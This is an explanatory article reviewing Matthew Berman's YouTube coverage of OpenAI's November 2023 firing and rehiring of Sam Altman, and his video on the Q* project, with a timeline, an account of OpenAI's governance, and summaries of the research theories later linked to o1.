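# Matthew Berman's coverage of Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI, November 2023

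## Matthew Berman, his channel and the five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 22 November it agreed to take him back. In between, the company had two interim chief executives, nearly all of its staff threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered Altman a job. Matthew Berman, an American YouTuber who covers AI, published a video on the firing the day after it happened. Ten days later he published a much longer one on Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an OpenAI research project that the press had linked to the affair. He returned to the story in November 2025, when more of the inside account had become public.

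### From Sonar to Forward Future

Berman covered the story as a former founder rather than a reporter. According to *Matthew Berman*, a profile by the software engineering conference AI Engineer, he moved to San Francisco in 2009 and spent nearly two years at 500 Startups, an investor in young companies. He started his own company, Sonar Technologies, in response to a complaint from Taylor Wang, who worked at a business named Mayvenn, that customers kept sending text messages and the staff had no good way to answer them all. Berman built a prototype over six weeks of nights and weekends. After finding more customers, he left 500 Startups to run Sonar, and his former boss, Christine Tsai, invested. Sonar's customers later included the property site Zillow and the scooter company Bird.

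In December 2019 Marchex, which sells software for analysing companies' phone calls, bought Sonar for $12.5 million in cash and stock, with up to $1.5 million more in stock if sales went well. Berman stayed on to run Sonar until May 2023. In his farewell he said he had spent nine years with the business and intended to go deeper into AI, but had not settled on a next venture.

By then he was probably already making videos about it. PrometheusRoot's *Matthew Berman*, a short web profile that gives no sources for its dates, dates the start of the channel, as a solo project, to early 2023, though the YouTube account is much older. If that is right, Berman had been running the channel for less than a year when the board fired Altman, and was still looking after Sonar for part of that time.

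Berman mainly covered AI models and tools rather than corporate news. Video Highlight's *Matthew Berman*, an index on a site that summarises YouTube videos by machine, gives a fair idea of his output in late 2023. On 29 November he posted a tutorial on giving each AI agent in a team its own language model, running on the user's computer. On 4 December he posted a half-hour video on Orca 2, a small model from Microsoft, and later that month two videos on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, one titled "Mixtral 8x7B DESTROYS Other Models (MoE = AGI?)". The channel's titles ordinarily used capital letters and hinted at AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), so similar titles on the OpenAI videos are weak evidence of how excited he was about that story.

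The solo project has since become a media company, Forward Future, which Berman runs with a co-founder, Nick Wentz. On an undated page about itself, Forward Future claims more than 600,000 YouTube subscribers, more than 800,000 daily newsletter readers and at least 25,000 weekly viewers for a Friday live show. CreatorDB's *Matthew_Berman*, an independent count, listed the channel at 630,000 subscribers on 25 August 2026. In May 2025 Berman interviewed Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft and one of the main figures in the events of November 2023.

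None of those figures describes the channel during the crisis. The earliest dated count, in vidIQ's *Matthew Berman YouTube Channel Stats*, is 466,000 subscribers and about 54 million views on 12 May 2025, a year and a half after the firing. The audience in November 2023 was presumably smaller, but how much smaller is unknown.

### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it kept the nonprofit and set up a for-profit business under it so that it could raise money from investors.

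The nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., and its board of directors sat at the top of OpenAI's structure. Below it was a partnership, OpenAI LP, in which employees and outside investors held stakes. The partnership was the majority owner of a company called OpenAI LLC, and Microsoft was the minority owner. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a legal analysis, the partnership was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion, and everyone who invested in it signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern it and that it would operate for the nonprofit's charitable purposes.

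Investors also accepted a cap on their returns. In its account of the partnership, OpenAI said that it negotiated the cap in advance with each investor and that anything above it went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at any time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the nonprofit's mission might conflict.

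Microsoft, the main investor, had committed about $10 billion in cash and computing credits but had no seat on the board. Confino (2023) wrote in *Fortune* during the crisis that Nadella was backing OpenAI with billions and still could not tell it what to do. Under OpenAI's charter, the company's primary duty was to "humanity", so in practice no shareholder could overrule the directors. The board was even responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis, described the board as answerable only to itself.

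Six people sat on the board at the start of 17 November. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chairman and OpenAI's president; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the independent directors owned OpenAI equity, as the company noted in its announcement of the firing, which the Japanese technology site The Bridge reproduced.

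Sutskever and the three independents voted Altman out. Altman and Brockman took no part. Under the bylaws, a majority of the board, in this case four of six, could remove a director by written consent, without prior warning or a formal meeting. A year earlier the board had nine members, and four votes would have been one short of a majority. Three directors had left during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

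OpenAI has since changed this structure. After a recapitalisation, it consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group. D'Angelo still sits on the foundation's board.

### The firing and the return, day by day

Altman learned of the decision on a video call at around noon, California time, on Friday 17 November, a few minutes before it took effect. Sutskever told Brockman on a second call within half an hour. The directors announced the decision publicly about thirty minutes after that, writing that they had carried out a review, that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them, and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company.

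The board gave no example, then or in the days that followed, of what Altman had been less than candid about, and this shaped all of the early coverage, including Berman's. Fuller reasons came out over the next two and a half years, and some of them were given under oath.

The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay and report to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported the next morning that Brockman and Altman were "shocked and saddened". Three senior researchers also left: Aleksander Mądry, Szymon Sidor and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft had received almost no notice, and its share price fell.

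By Saturday 18 November, several investors were trying to reverse Altman's firing. *The Verge* reported that the directors were discussing his return, and that they had agreed in principle to resign but had then let a deadline pass. A lot of money was at stake, because Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Berman's first surviving video on the firing dates from this day.

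On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. *Wild Times at OpenAI, Do Generative AI and Politics Mix?*, a newsletter account of the week, describes Murati, whom the board had just made interim CEO, as championing their reinstatement. In a text exchange from the period of the ouster, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". The exchange surfaced in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

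The talks failed that night, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. At least two people had reportedly declined the job first: Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Dario Amodei, who ran the rival laboratory Anthropic, had turned down talks that could have led to a merger with OpenAI. Dozens of OpenAI employees announced that they were leaving.

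By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research unit, with Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry alongside them. For a day or so this looked like the ending. In *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, Meyer (2023) reported as fact that Monday morning that the two men now worked for Microsoft, and marked as uncertain, with a bracketed question mark, only whether Shear's appointment was temporary.

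The same day, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and added that he would do everything he could to reunite the company. The programme notes for TWiT's *Competitive Pantomime* (2023) quote the post.

His change of mind was not enough to settle the matter. Without Altman and Brockman the board had four members, and the three independent directors were still a majority. The staff and Microsoft had no formal way to remove them, and could only put pressure on them by leaving them in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

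The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was already Wednesday the 22nd on the East Coast, so accounts give either date. OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board, with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, alongside Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted for the firing, only D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman also made concessions. He and Brockman did not get their seats back, and he accepted an internal investigation into his conduct.

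### What survives of Berman's coverage

There is little public record of what Berman said during these events. His video of 18 November, just under eight minutes long, is titled "Sam Altman Fired UPDATES", followed by the words "Backstabbing, Safety Concerns, Departures, Chaos!" The next on record is his 35-minute Q* video of 28 November. The third main item is from 4 November 2025, when he returned to the subject of the firing.

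Video Highlight also lists a nine-minute video on Sutskever from 5 September 2024, "Ex-OpenAI Founder Ilya Sutskever Strikes Back!", and two from November 2024 with Q* or "Q-Star" in their titles. These show that Berman kept following the people and the project, but his view of the firing can't be determined from the titles alone.

No video is on record for 17, 19, 20, 21 or 22 November 2023. Those days covered most of the crisis, including Shear's appointment, the Microsoft offer, the staff letter, Sutskever's regret and Altman's return. The gap doesn't show that Berman was silent, because the index covers only 195 of his 685 videos. At the rate vidIQ measured in 2025, a little over three videos a week, he would have posted four or five between 18 and 28 November, but the index has none. The word "UPDATES" in the first title may refer to an earlier video from Friday 17 November, although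 the description doesn't link to one.

The evidence for the two videos of November 2023 consists of Berman's own titles, descriptions and lists of links, together with summaries that software generated from the audio. The titles and links reliably establish which posts and articles he had in front of him, but the summaries are less reliable. Video Highlight's summary of *Sam Altman Fired UPDATES* calls Sutskever "Ilia Suver" and says "the speaker" is grateful for an outpouring of support that felt like reading his own eulogy. Berman was almost certainly reading aloud from Altman's posts on X, several of which he linked below the video. The summary of "What Is Q*?" contains a worse error. It changes the project's name to "QAR" and expands that as "Question-Answering Research", which has no basis in any reporting on Q*.

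Errors like these mostly affect names and who is speaking. The summaries are fairly reliable evidence of which topics Berman covered and which way he leaned, but a poor guide to his wording. An opinion that a summary doesn't clearly attribute could be Berman's or that of somebody he was quoting.

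## What Berman said the day after the firing

"Sam Altman Fired UPDATES", from Saturday 18 November, is Berman's only video on record from the five days of the crisis. He acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI's board knew why it had fired Altman, but guessed that the cause was a disagreement over how fast the company should release products and make money. He firmly sided with Altman.

### His sources that weekend

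Berman put eight links under the video. One led to OpenAI's announcement of the firing. The other seven led to posts on X: three by Altman, two by the technology journalist Kara Swisher, one by Brockman, and one by a user called Killian, who listed resignations.

The number in an X post's address encodes when it was posted. These numbers date the seven posts from about 1:45 on Friday afternoon to about 12:45 on Saturday morning, California time, so Berman was working from roughly the first half-day of the story. Video Highlight's summary includes nothing about Saturday's talks to bring Altman back, so Berman probably recorded before news of them broke. Anything made early that day dated quickly, and by Saturday evening Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, was comparing the plot changes to a season of the television drama *Succession*.

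Four of the seven posts came from the two men who had just lost their positions. Berman's information about the directors' side came from the announcement and what Swisher's sources had told her.

One post Berman read out was a joke by Altman that if he started "going off", the board should go after him for the full value of his shares. Berman explained that Altman had no financial interest in OpenAI, so the shares were worth little or nothing. He also showed a reply suggesting that Altman start an AI company out of spite, like a character who opens a coffee shop for that reason in an episode of the comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm*. Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI* describes a burst of memes after the news.

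Berman's report of the resignations was well supported, since the technology news site The Information had also reported that the three senior researchers had left. His account of who knew about the firing in advance is muddled, at least as the software summarised it. It lists Sutskever, Murati, Brockman and Microsoft as knowing, and gives Microsoft a 50% stake. Microsoft was a minority owner and had about one minute's notice, according to *Altman Out*, a video by the rival YouTube channel AI Explained. According to Brockman's own post, he did not know in advance. He wrote that Sutskever texted him at 12:19 p.m. and told him four minutes later that he was off the board, by which time Altman had already lost his job.

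The software may have caused the mistake, but people made similar ones without it. The blogger John Gruber, for example, wrote that Brockman found out five minutes *before* the sacking. His comment appears in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running collection of press excerpts on a technology blog.

### The charge against Altman

Berman's most careful point, which was correct, was that the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour without showing any evidence. O'Brien reported that morning that OpenAI had declined to answer the Associated Press's questions about the details of this accusation. AI Explained was puzzled by the same question, because whatever Altman had done was bad enough for the board to fire him without notice, yet several senior colleagues had resigned in sympathy with him.

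Over the weekend Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, ruled out "malfeasance" and any financial, business, safety or security cause in an internal memo obtained by the news site Axios. He blamed a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board. The first concrete examples reached the press days later, when the reporter Kali Hays wrote that Sutskever had passed on two explanations he was said to have received from the board: Altman had given two people the same project, and had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. One of Hays's sources said employees found neither explanation persuasive.

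Berman reported one point against Altman, which was that the directors who voted to remove him felt he was manipulative and headstrong and wanted to make decisions without consulting them properly. This most likely came from Swisher, because neither the announcement nor the posts by Altman and Brockman would have contained it. The testimony was anonymous, and Berman added that nobody had disclosed the details behind it.

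Better evidence came within days from a named source, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years. He wrote that Altman was always nice to him but had lied to him "on various occasions", and had been "deceptive, manipulative, and worse" to others. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* also excerpts a column by the journalist Eric Newcomer, who heard from sources that some directors thought they couldn't oversee the company because they couldn't believe what Altman told them. If so, the complaints about Altman's manner and his candour were much the same, though Berman had treated the first as a matter of personality and the second as an unexplained accusation.

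### Two camps

Berman thought that OpenAI's leadership had split, with Sutskever and Murati on one side and Altman and Brockman on the other. He had good grounds for placing Sutskever on the side opposing Altman. Swisher's sources said that Sutskever, the chief scientist, was "at the center of this" after growing tension with Altman and Brockman over role and influence, and Brockman wrote that Sutskever delivered the news on both calls.

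Murati's place in the scheme looks like Berman's inference. He knew from Brockman's post that she had heard about the firing the night before, and he said that she seemed to have had no part in the decision but had supported it. That is weak evidence of an alliance, since an executive who learns on a Thursday night that she will be running the company on Friday may go along with it without having taken a side. There was also evidence against an alliance at the time. *Altman Out* cited a *Wired* interview in which Murati said she had found no better way towards AGI than "iterative deployment", meaning the release of models in steps so that the company can learn from how people use them. She was defending what OpenAI had been doing under Altman on the issue that Berman thought had divided the two camps, and by Sunday she was working for Altman's return.

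Berman suggested that the split was over the pace of releases and the pursuit of profit inside an unusual nonprofit structure. Reporters were hearing similar explanations. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) collected the main reports on Saturday afternoon. A person with direct knowledge had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the speed of development, how to commercialise products and how to reduce potential harms. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* had heard from several current and former employees that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive about starting new products. Swisher's sources pointed more specifically to OpenAI's developer conference earlier that month, and to the way Altman introduced a new store there, as the moment when he pushed "too far, too fast".

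AI Explained was more sceptical than Berman that the firing was simply a contest between caution and speed, and had two good reasons. Sutskever had reposted Altman's promotion of the developer conference, so he can't have objected to the event itself. And Mądry, one of the researchers who resigned, had taken charge about three weeks earlier of the team meant to guard against catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. If the board had fired Altman for the sake of safety, it was odd for the head of that team to leave in protest. Berman also named Mądry and described him as the head of AI risk, but there is no sign that he saw this problem.

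### What he passed over

The most important report missing from Berman's links came from The Information on Friday. It said the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The Information also had a transcript of that afternoon's emergency staff meeting, where at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". He said he could understand why they chose the word but disagreed with it. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he told them. That mission was to build AGI that benefits everyone.

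This was the fullest defence of the firing any director had given, and it came from the man at the centre of it. AI Explained quoted it at length, but it appears in neither Berman's links nor the summary. Berman's title includes "Safety Concerns", so he may have said more about safety than the summary preserves. But the title also includes "Backstabbing", and a viewer who had heard Altman and Brockman in their own words, but Sutskever only through other people, would have had little reason to question that word.

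Berman also seems to have said nothing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. A commenter on its online forum, in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, pointed out that two of the four remaining directors, Toner and McCauley, had ties to the movement. Later commentary often mentioned this connection, but on 18 November it was still only a fact about the directors' backgrounds, and leaving it out did no harm.

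### His verdict

Berman found the news heartbreaking. He considered Altman one of the best operators, founders and technologists of his generation, and talked at length about the many founders who were posting about how Altman had helped them. Berman had built and sold a start-up himself, so he knew their position well. Their gratitude was presumably sincere, but it was little evidence of whether Altman had been honest with his board. Berman thought that Altman and Brockman would be fine and might soon announce a new company, which AI Explained also expected.

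Berman harshly criticized the directors, calling the changes at the top absurd and wondering what the company had been thinking. He said Altman had given OpenAI a great deal of his time, while the board gave it a few hours a month, though the summary has no source for that figure. Board members had no financial incentive tied to the company's success. The video also included the suggestion that the firing might come to be seen as one of the worst decisions a board had ever made. That remark appears in the summary's part on Swisher's reporting, so Berman may have been repeating someone else, though it fits the rest of what he said.

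Many people in Silicon Valley were saying the same. The investor Ron Conway called the firing "irresponsible" and a "Board coup" without equal since Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. Ashlee Vance of Bloomberg compared it to Apple firing Jobs after the iPhone had become a best-seller. Jobs had lost his fight in 1985 after two disappointing products, whereas Altman was running the most talked-about company in the industry.

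Such a strong verdict is hard to reconcile with Berman's own point about evidence. If nobody outside the boardroom knew what Altman had done, no outsider could say whether firing him was a mistake. Berman could, however, judge how the directors had gone about it.

### Should the directors have had a stake?

Berman's complaint about incentives rests on the common business idea that a director who owns shares loses money when the company suffers, and so has a reason to think hard before removing a successful chief executive. OpenAI's independent directors owned no shares and would lose no money if the company collapsed. Employees and investors stood to lose a lot. The analysts Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball estimated that the planned share sale would have made key employees' holdings worth more than $10 million each. By Monday, Reuters reported that some investors feared losing hundreds of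 millions of dollars and were looking into legal action against the board.

But OpenAI had deliberately kept its directors' interests separate. In the announcement Berman linked (quoted in a forum post also titled *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*), the board wrote that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission". A director with shares gains from an early launch and loses from a delay, and the nonprofit needed someone impartial to make those decisions. OpenAI therefore limited directors' stakes.

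Ben Thompson, a business analyst who had little sympathy for the outcome, made this case during the crisis. The board's responsibility, he wrote, "is not to make money". If the directors believed that Altman wasn't building AI for humanity's benefit, they had the power to fire him and were doing their job by using it. Toner went further when Altman's executives warned the directors that their actions could bring the company down. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, she replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." For a director who takes that view, the size of the investors' losses can't settle whether the decision was right.

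Berman's version of the argument has two further problems. First, Altman had no equity either, as Berman told his viewers when he explained the joke about the shares. If having no stake makes a director careless, it ought to make a chief executive careless too. Thompson had worried about this, and thought it ironic that the same arrangement had now cost Altman his job. Second, the picture of distant, part-time directors fits only three of the four people who voted for the firing. The fourth, Sutskever, worked at OpenAI full time, and every report put him at the centre of it.

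The complaint about time is harder to answer. Independence removes one source of bias, but it doesn't give a director knowledge of the company or good judgement about how to act on it. The nonprofit's mission didn't require the board to give its largest investor only a minute's warning, or to publish a serious accusation without an example. The journalist David Goldman thought that removing Altman might have been logical, given what the directors feared, but that the abrupt and opaque way they did it "defied logic" and risked more damage than leaving him in place. When an employee asked Sutskever on Friday whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, even he agreed that something about it was not ideal.

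## Berman's Q* video and what the project turned out to be

Q* became public on the evening of Wednesday 22 November 2023, about a day after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Reuters and The Information reported that the company had built a model that could solve some maths problems, and that the work had alarmed some of its staff. Six days later Berman published "What Is Q*? The Leaked AGI BREAKTHROUGH That Almost Killed OpenAI". He linked the project to the firing on thin evidence, then went through the theories about how Q* worked. Some of the theories were good, though the best mostly came from people he was quoting.

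### The press reports and the denial

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) relied on two anonymous sources. They said that before the firing, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of the sources said Q* could solve maths problems at the level of grade-school pupils if it had vast computing resources. Reuters never saw the letter, got no reply from the staff who wrote it, and couldn't check what Q* could do.

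A model that reliably solved school maths problems could be frightening because it might be reasoning in a way that would carry over to science. Reuters explained that a language model predicts likely next words, so its answers to the same question can vary widely, while a maths problem has only one right answer.

In a calmer story, The Information reported that some OpenAI staff doubted the company had proper safeguards for selling such advanced models. In a follow-up, *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, Palazzolo (2023) wrote that Q* could solve maths problems it had not seen before. She considered that a big deal, but described her publication's original story as "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters's.

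OpenAI responded quickly, but its response was narrower than many people took it to be. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy, which leaves open whether there was a letter. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI has caused a stir* (2023) cites an anonymous source who did deny it, saying that the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress played no part in the firing.

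Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, published the day before Berman's video, also reported that the board had received no formal communication about Q*. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same, and added that it wasn't clear anyone had ever written a letter, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). All these sources may have been close to the directors, and some may have been the same people. The three denials therefore can't be counted as independent evidence, but Reuters' sources never produced the letter.

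### Did Q* cause the firing?

According to Video Highlight's summary, Berman told viewers that the researchers' letter led to the firing. He described the underlying conflict as one between Altman, who wanted to commercialize the discovery, and a board that put safety first. He also reported that OpenAI denied the connection, although he had titled the video with the claim that Q* almost killed the company. This framing was fairly common, and TechRadar ran nearly the same headline, *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company*.

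Berman's claim was close to the first version of the Reuters story. The web address he linked still contains the words "ouster" and "precipitated by letter". The later version's headline says only that researchers warned the board "ahead of" the ouster, and its text describes the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. That list included commercializing advances before understanding the consequences, which is probably where Berman got his two sides. So even if the sources were right about everything, they did not say that Altman was fired over Q* alone.

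The summary also includes a claim that the board and top researchers were willing to shut OpenAI down rather than release the technology. Neither Reuters nor The Information seems to have reported that. The nearest thing is Toner's remark, made about the firing and not Q*, that OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with its mission.

Berman pointed to a remark Altman made at a summit in San Francisco the day before the firing. Altman said he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the last couple of weeks. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, wrote only that Altman may have been referring to Q*, though the remark does sound like it. It would also be strange for a chief executive to hide a dangerous discovery from his board and then boast about it at a summit of world leaders.

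The Information's chronology points to an earlier date for the breakthrough. AI Explained noted in "Q* - Clues to the Puzzle?" (2023) that Sutskever led the original work, developed reservations over the following months, and in July set up a team to work on controlling very advanced AI. The breakthrough therefore came before July, at least four months before the firing. Two other researchers later built Q* on Sutskever's method, and The Verge described a recent internal demonstration, so there could have been new developments in the autumn. But the basic idea was not a surprise that November, especially to Sutskever.

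Sutskever's change of mind also counts against Berman's account. If Sutskever had believed that Altman was about to release something that could threaten humanity, it's hard to see why he would want Altman back three days later. This isn't proof, because he might have decided that the collapse of OpenAI was the greater danger.

Before the Reuters story appeared, Shear, the second interim chief executive, wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. His knowledge was second-hand, and the board had reportedly not given him its detailed reasons in writing.

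Murati and Altman answered questions from The Verge the day after Berman's video. People have often quoted Murati as saying that the firing had nothing to do with safety, and BGR's "Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?" paraphrased her that way. The exchange, which *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of "new secret AI project"* reprints, is less clear. Murati was answering a question about whether OpenAI's approach to safety work was changing because of the week's events when she said, "No. This has nothing to do with safety." She may have meant the whole affair.

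When the interviewer asked about Q*, Altman said he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". People don't usually call a made-up story a leak, so this is decent evidence that the project was real. BGR thought the answer suggested that the concerns in the letter were real too, but the interviewer had asked about the model and hadn't mentioned a letter.

Berman's weakest piece of evidence was a clip of Altman talking about whether OpenAI had built a tool or a "creature". Berman used it as a hint that Altman had seen something extraordinary shortly before the board fired him. AI Explained had watched the clip to the end and rejected that reading, because Altman goes on to say he is glad that people now think of the technology as part of the toolbox, which suggests roughly the opposite.

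Q* may have added to the directors' unease, but little supports a larger role than that.

### The theories Berman collected

Berman described the video as a collection of everything he could find, and its links include two research papers and several posts by AI researchers. Much of the video relayed other people's ideas.

The name was the first clue that people seized on. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, Q* is standard notation for the value of the best possible choices:

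$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is an action, *r* is the immediate reward and *s′* is the situation that follows. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning estimates these values from experience, and a system with the exact values could simply choose the highest-valued action every time.

The star also suggested A* (pronounced "A star"), a method for finding the shortest route through a network. At each step, it extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. A system that combined the two ideas could treat a half-finished proof as a point in the network and each possible next line as a link to another point, using learned values to choose which links to try.

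The summary presents this as a first, "tin hat" theory, which is almost certainly not Berman's. He linked a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that proposed the same three ideas as the summary: tree-of-thoughts reasoning, reward models and synthetic data. Lambert was more confident about these ideas than about the pun on A*. In tree-of-thoughts reasoning, a model proposes several possible next steps, scores them and explores the most promising, much as a chess program explores moves.

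Peter Liu of Google DeepMind suggested instead that the star in Q* came from STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. Reuters had mentioned grade-school maths, and Liu remembered that STaR had improved a model's results on a well-known set of such problems. The method lets a model learn from its own worked reasoning, using a large set of questions with known answers and only a handful of human-written explanations. The summary wrongly credits Liu with the paper, which is by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022).

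Berman explained it with a multiple-choice question: what can you use to carry a small dog? The options are a swimming pool, a basket, a dog show, a backyard and your own home. The loop works like this:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples and then writes its own reasoning for the new question. It might write that the answer must be something that can hold a small dog, that baskets are designed to hold things, and that the answer is therefore the basket.
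2. The program compares only the final answer with the correct one. If they match, it keeps the question, the reasoning and the answer as training data.
3. If the model chose the backyard, the program tells it that "basket" is correct and asks it to produce reasoning that leads there. If that works, the program keeps the new reasoning but removes the hint, as though the model had managed by itself.
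4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on everything the program kept. The improved model then attempts the questions again, and the process repeats until it stops getting better.

The summary of Berman's video leaves out the hint and describes the model as trying until it gets the answer right. Without the hint, the model learns nothing from questions it can't already answer.

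Zelikman and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a small model even then. After STaR training, it scored 72.5% on a set of five-option common-sense questions, against 60.0% when trained to give answers directly. GPT-3, about thirty times larger, scored 73.0%. On grade-school maths, STaR nearly doubled the score, but only from 5.8% to 10.7%.

The method's obvious weakness is that nobody checks the reasoning. A model that guesses at random among five options will be right about a fifth of the time, so it could choose the basket for a bad reason and then learn from that reason.

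**Process supervision.** The second paper Berman linked, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, deals with this problem. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, including Sutskever, wrote it at OpenAI in 2023. They paid people to mark individual steps in a model's maths solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and collected about 800,000 marks. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether each step was right.

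A solution's score was the probability that every step was correct, calculated by multiplying the scores for the steps. A solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would get only about 0.16, so one bad step was enough to give the whole solution a low score. To answer a problem, a model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions and the reward model chose the one with the highest score.

Choosing solutions by their steps solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. On recent science and maths exams that weren't in the models' training data, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the comparison wasn't quite fair, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured step-by-step feedback.

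Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, but they called doing so "a natural next step". AI Explained centred its theory of Q* on this paper, partly because Altman had credited the result to OpenAI's MathGen team, and Reuters had reported that the company merged a team of that name into a new "AI scientist" group. AI Explained thought Q* combined step-by-step checking with test-time computation, which means using more computing power while answering a question instead of during training. The Information had reported that Sutskever's team was experimenting with test-time computation.

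**Self-play and synthetic data.** Berman also discussed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated human experts and then surpassed them by playing against itself. He drew on a talk by the OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who explained that language models couldn't easily do the same because a program can quickly check who won a game of Go, but most writing has no such test of success. Maths is an exception, since a program can check many answers automatically, so it was a sensible place for OpenAI to start.

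Berman spent much of the video on synthetic data, which is AI-generated training material. It interested him because good human data was getting harder to obtain, and he mentioned Reddit restricting access to its posts. The Information had reported that Sutskever's breakthrough helped OpenAI get around a shortage of good data. Synthetic data overlaps with STaR, though the video listed them as separate theories. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the core of STaR as producing synthetic reasoning by sampling and then checking it.

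Near the end, Berman gave what seems to be his own view, that Q* probably combined several of these approaches: a new method of reasoning, self-training without people, and synthetic data. But he doubted that a model trained on a fixed set of data could come up with truly new ideas.

### The letter about encryption

Berman spent some of the video on an anonymous document circulating on Reddit that claimed to explain what Sutskever had seen. It described a system called Qualia that could reflect on its own decisions and had learned to decrypt text without the key. Berman then discussed whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check (the "P = NP" question) and whether we live in a simulation.

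Nobody is known to have authenticated the document, which had no named author. Its claims went far beyond the press reports, whose sources were excited about grade-school maths. It is unclear from the summary how much Berman believed the document. He seems to have treated the decryption claim mainly as a serious risk if true, but viewers first needed to know that there was no good reason to believe it.

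This document is easy to confuse with two other letters from the same fortnight. One is the researchers' warning in the Reuters story. The other, which Elon Musk shared on X, is a complaint supposedly from OpenAI staff about "deceit and manipulation" by Altman and Brockman. Platformer reported that the board never received that one either.

### Strawberry and o1

The first good evidence about the guesses came in July 2024, when Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Strawberry. According to the version on TechCentral, Strawberry was the new name for Q*, and a source familiar with the project said it resembled STaR. It involved a special kind of post-training, the stage when developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, had no inside knowledge of Strawberry, but he called the prospect of models improving themselves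 this way "both exciting and terrifying".

Metz (2024) reported that OpenAI released the result on 12 September 2024 as o1, a model that spends more time computing before it answers. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* later described the 2023 breakthrough behind Q* as a combination of language models, reinforcement learning and test-time computation. All three already existed, and the achievement was getting them to work together.

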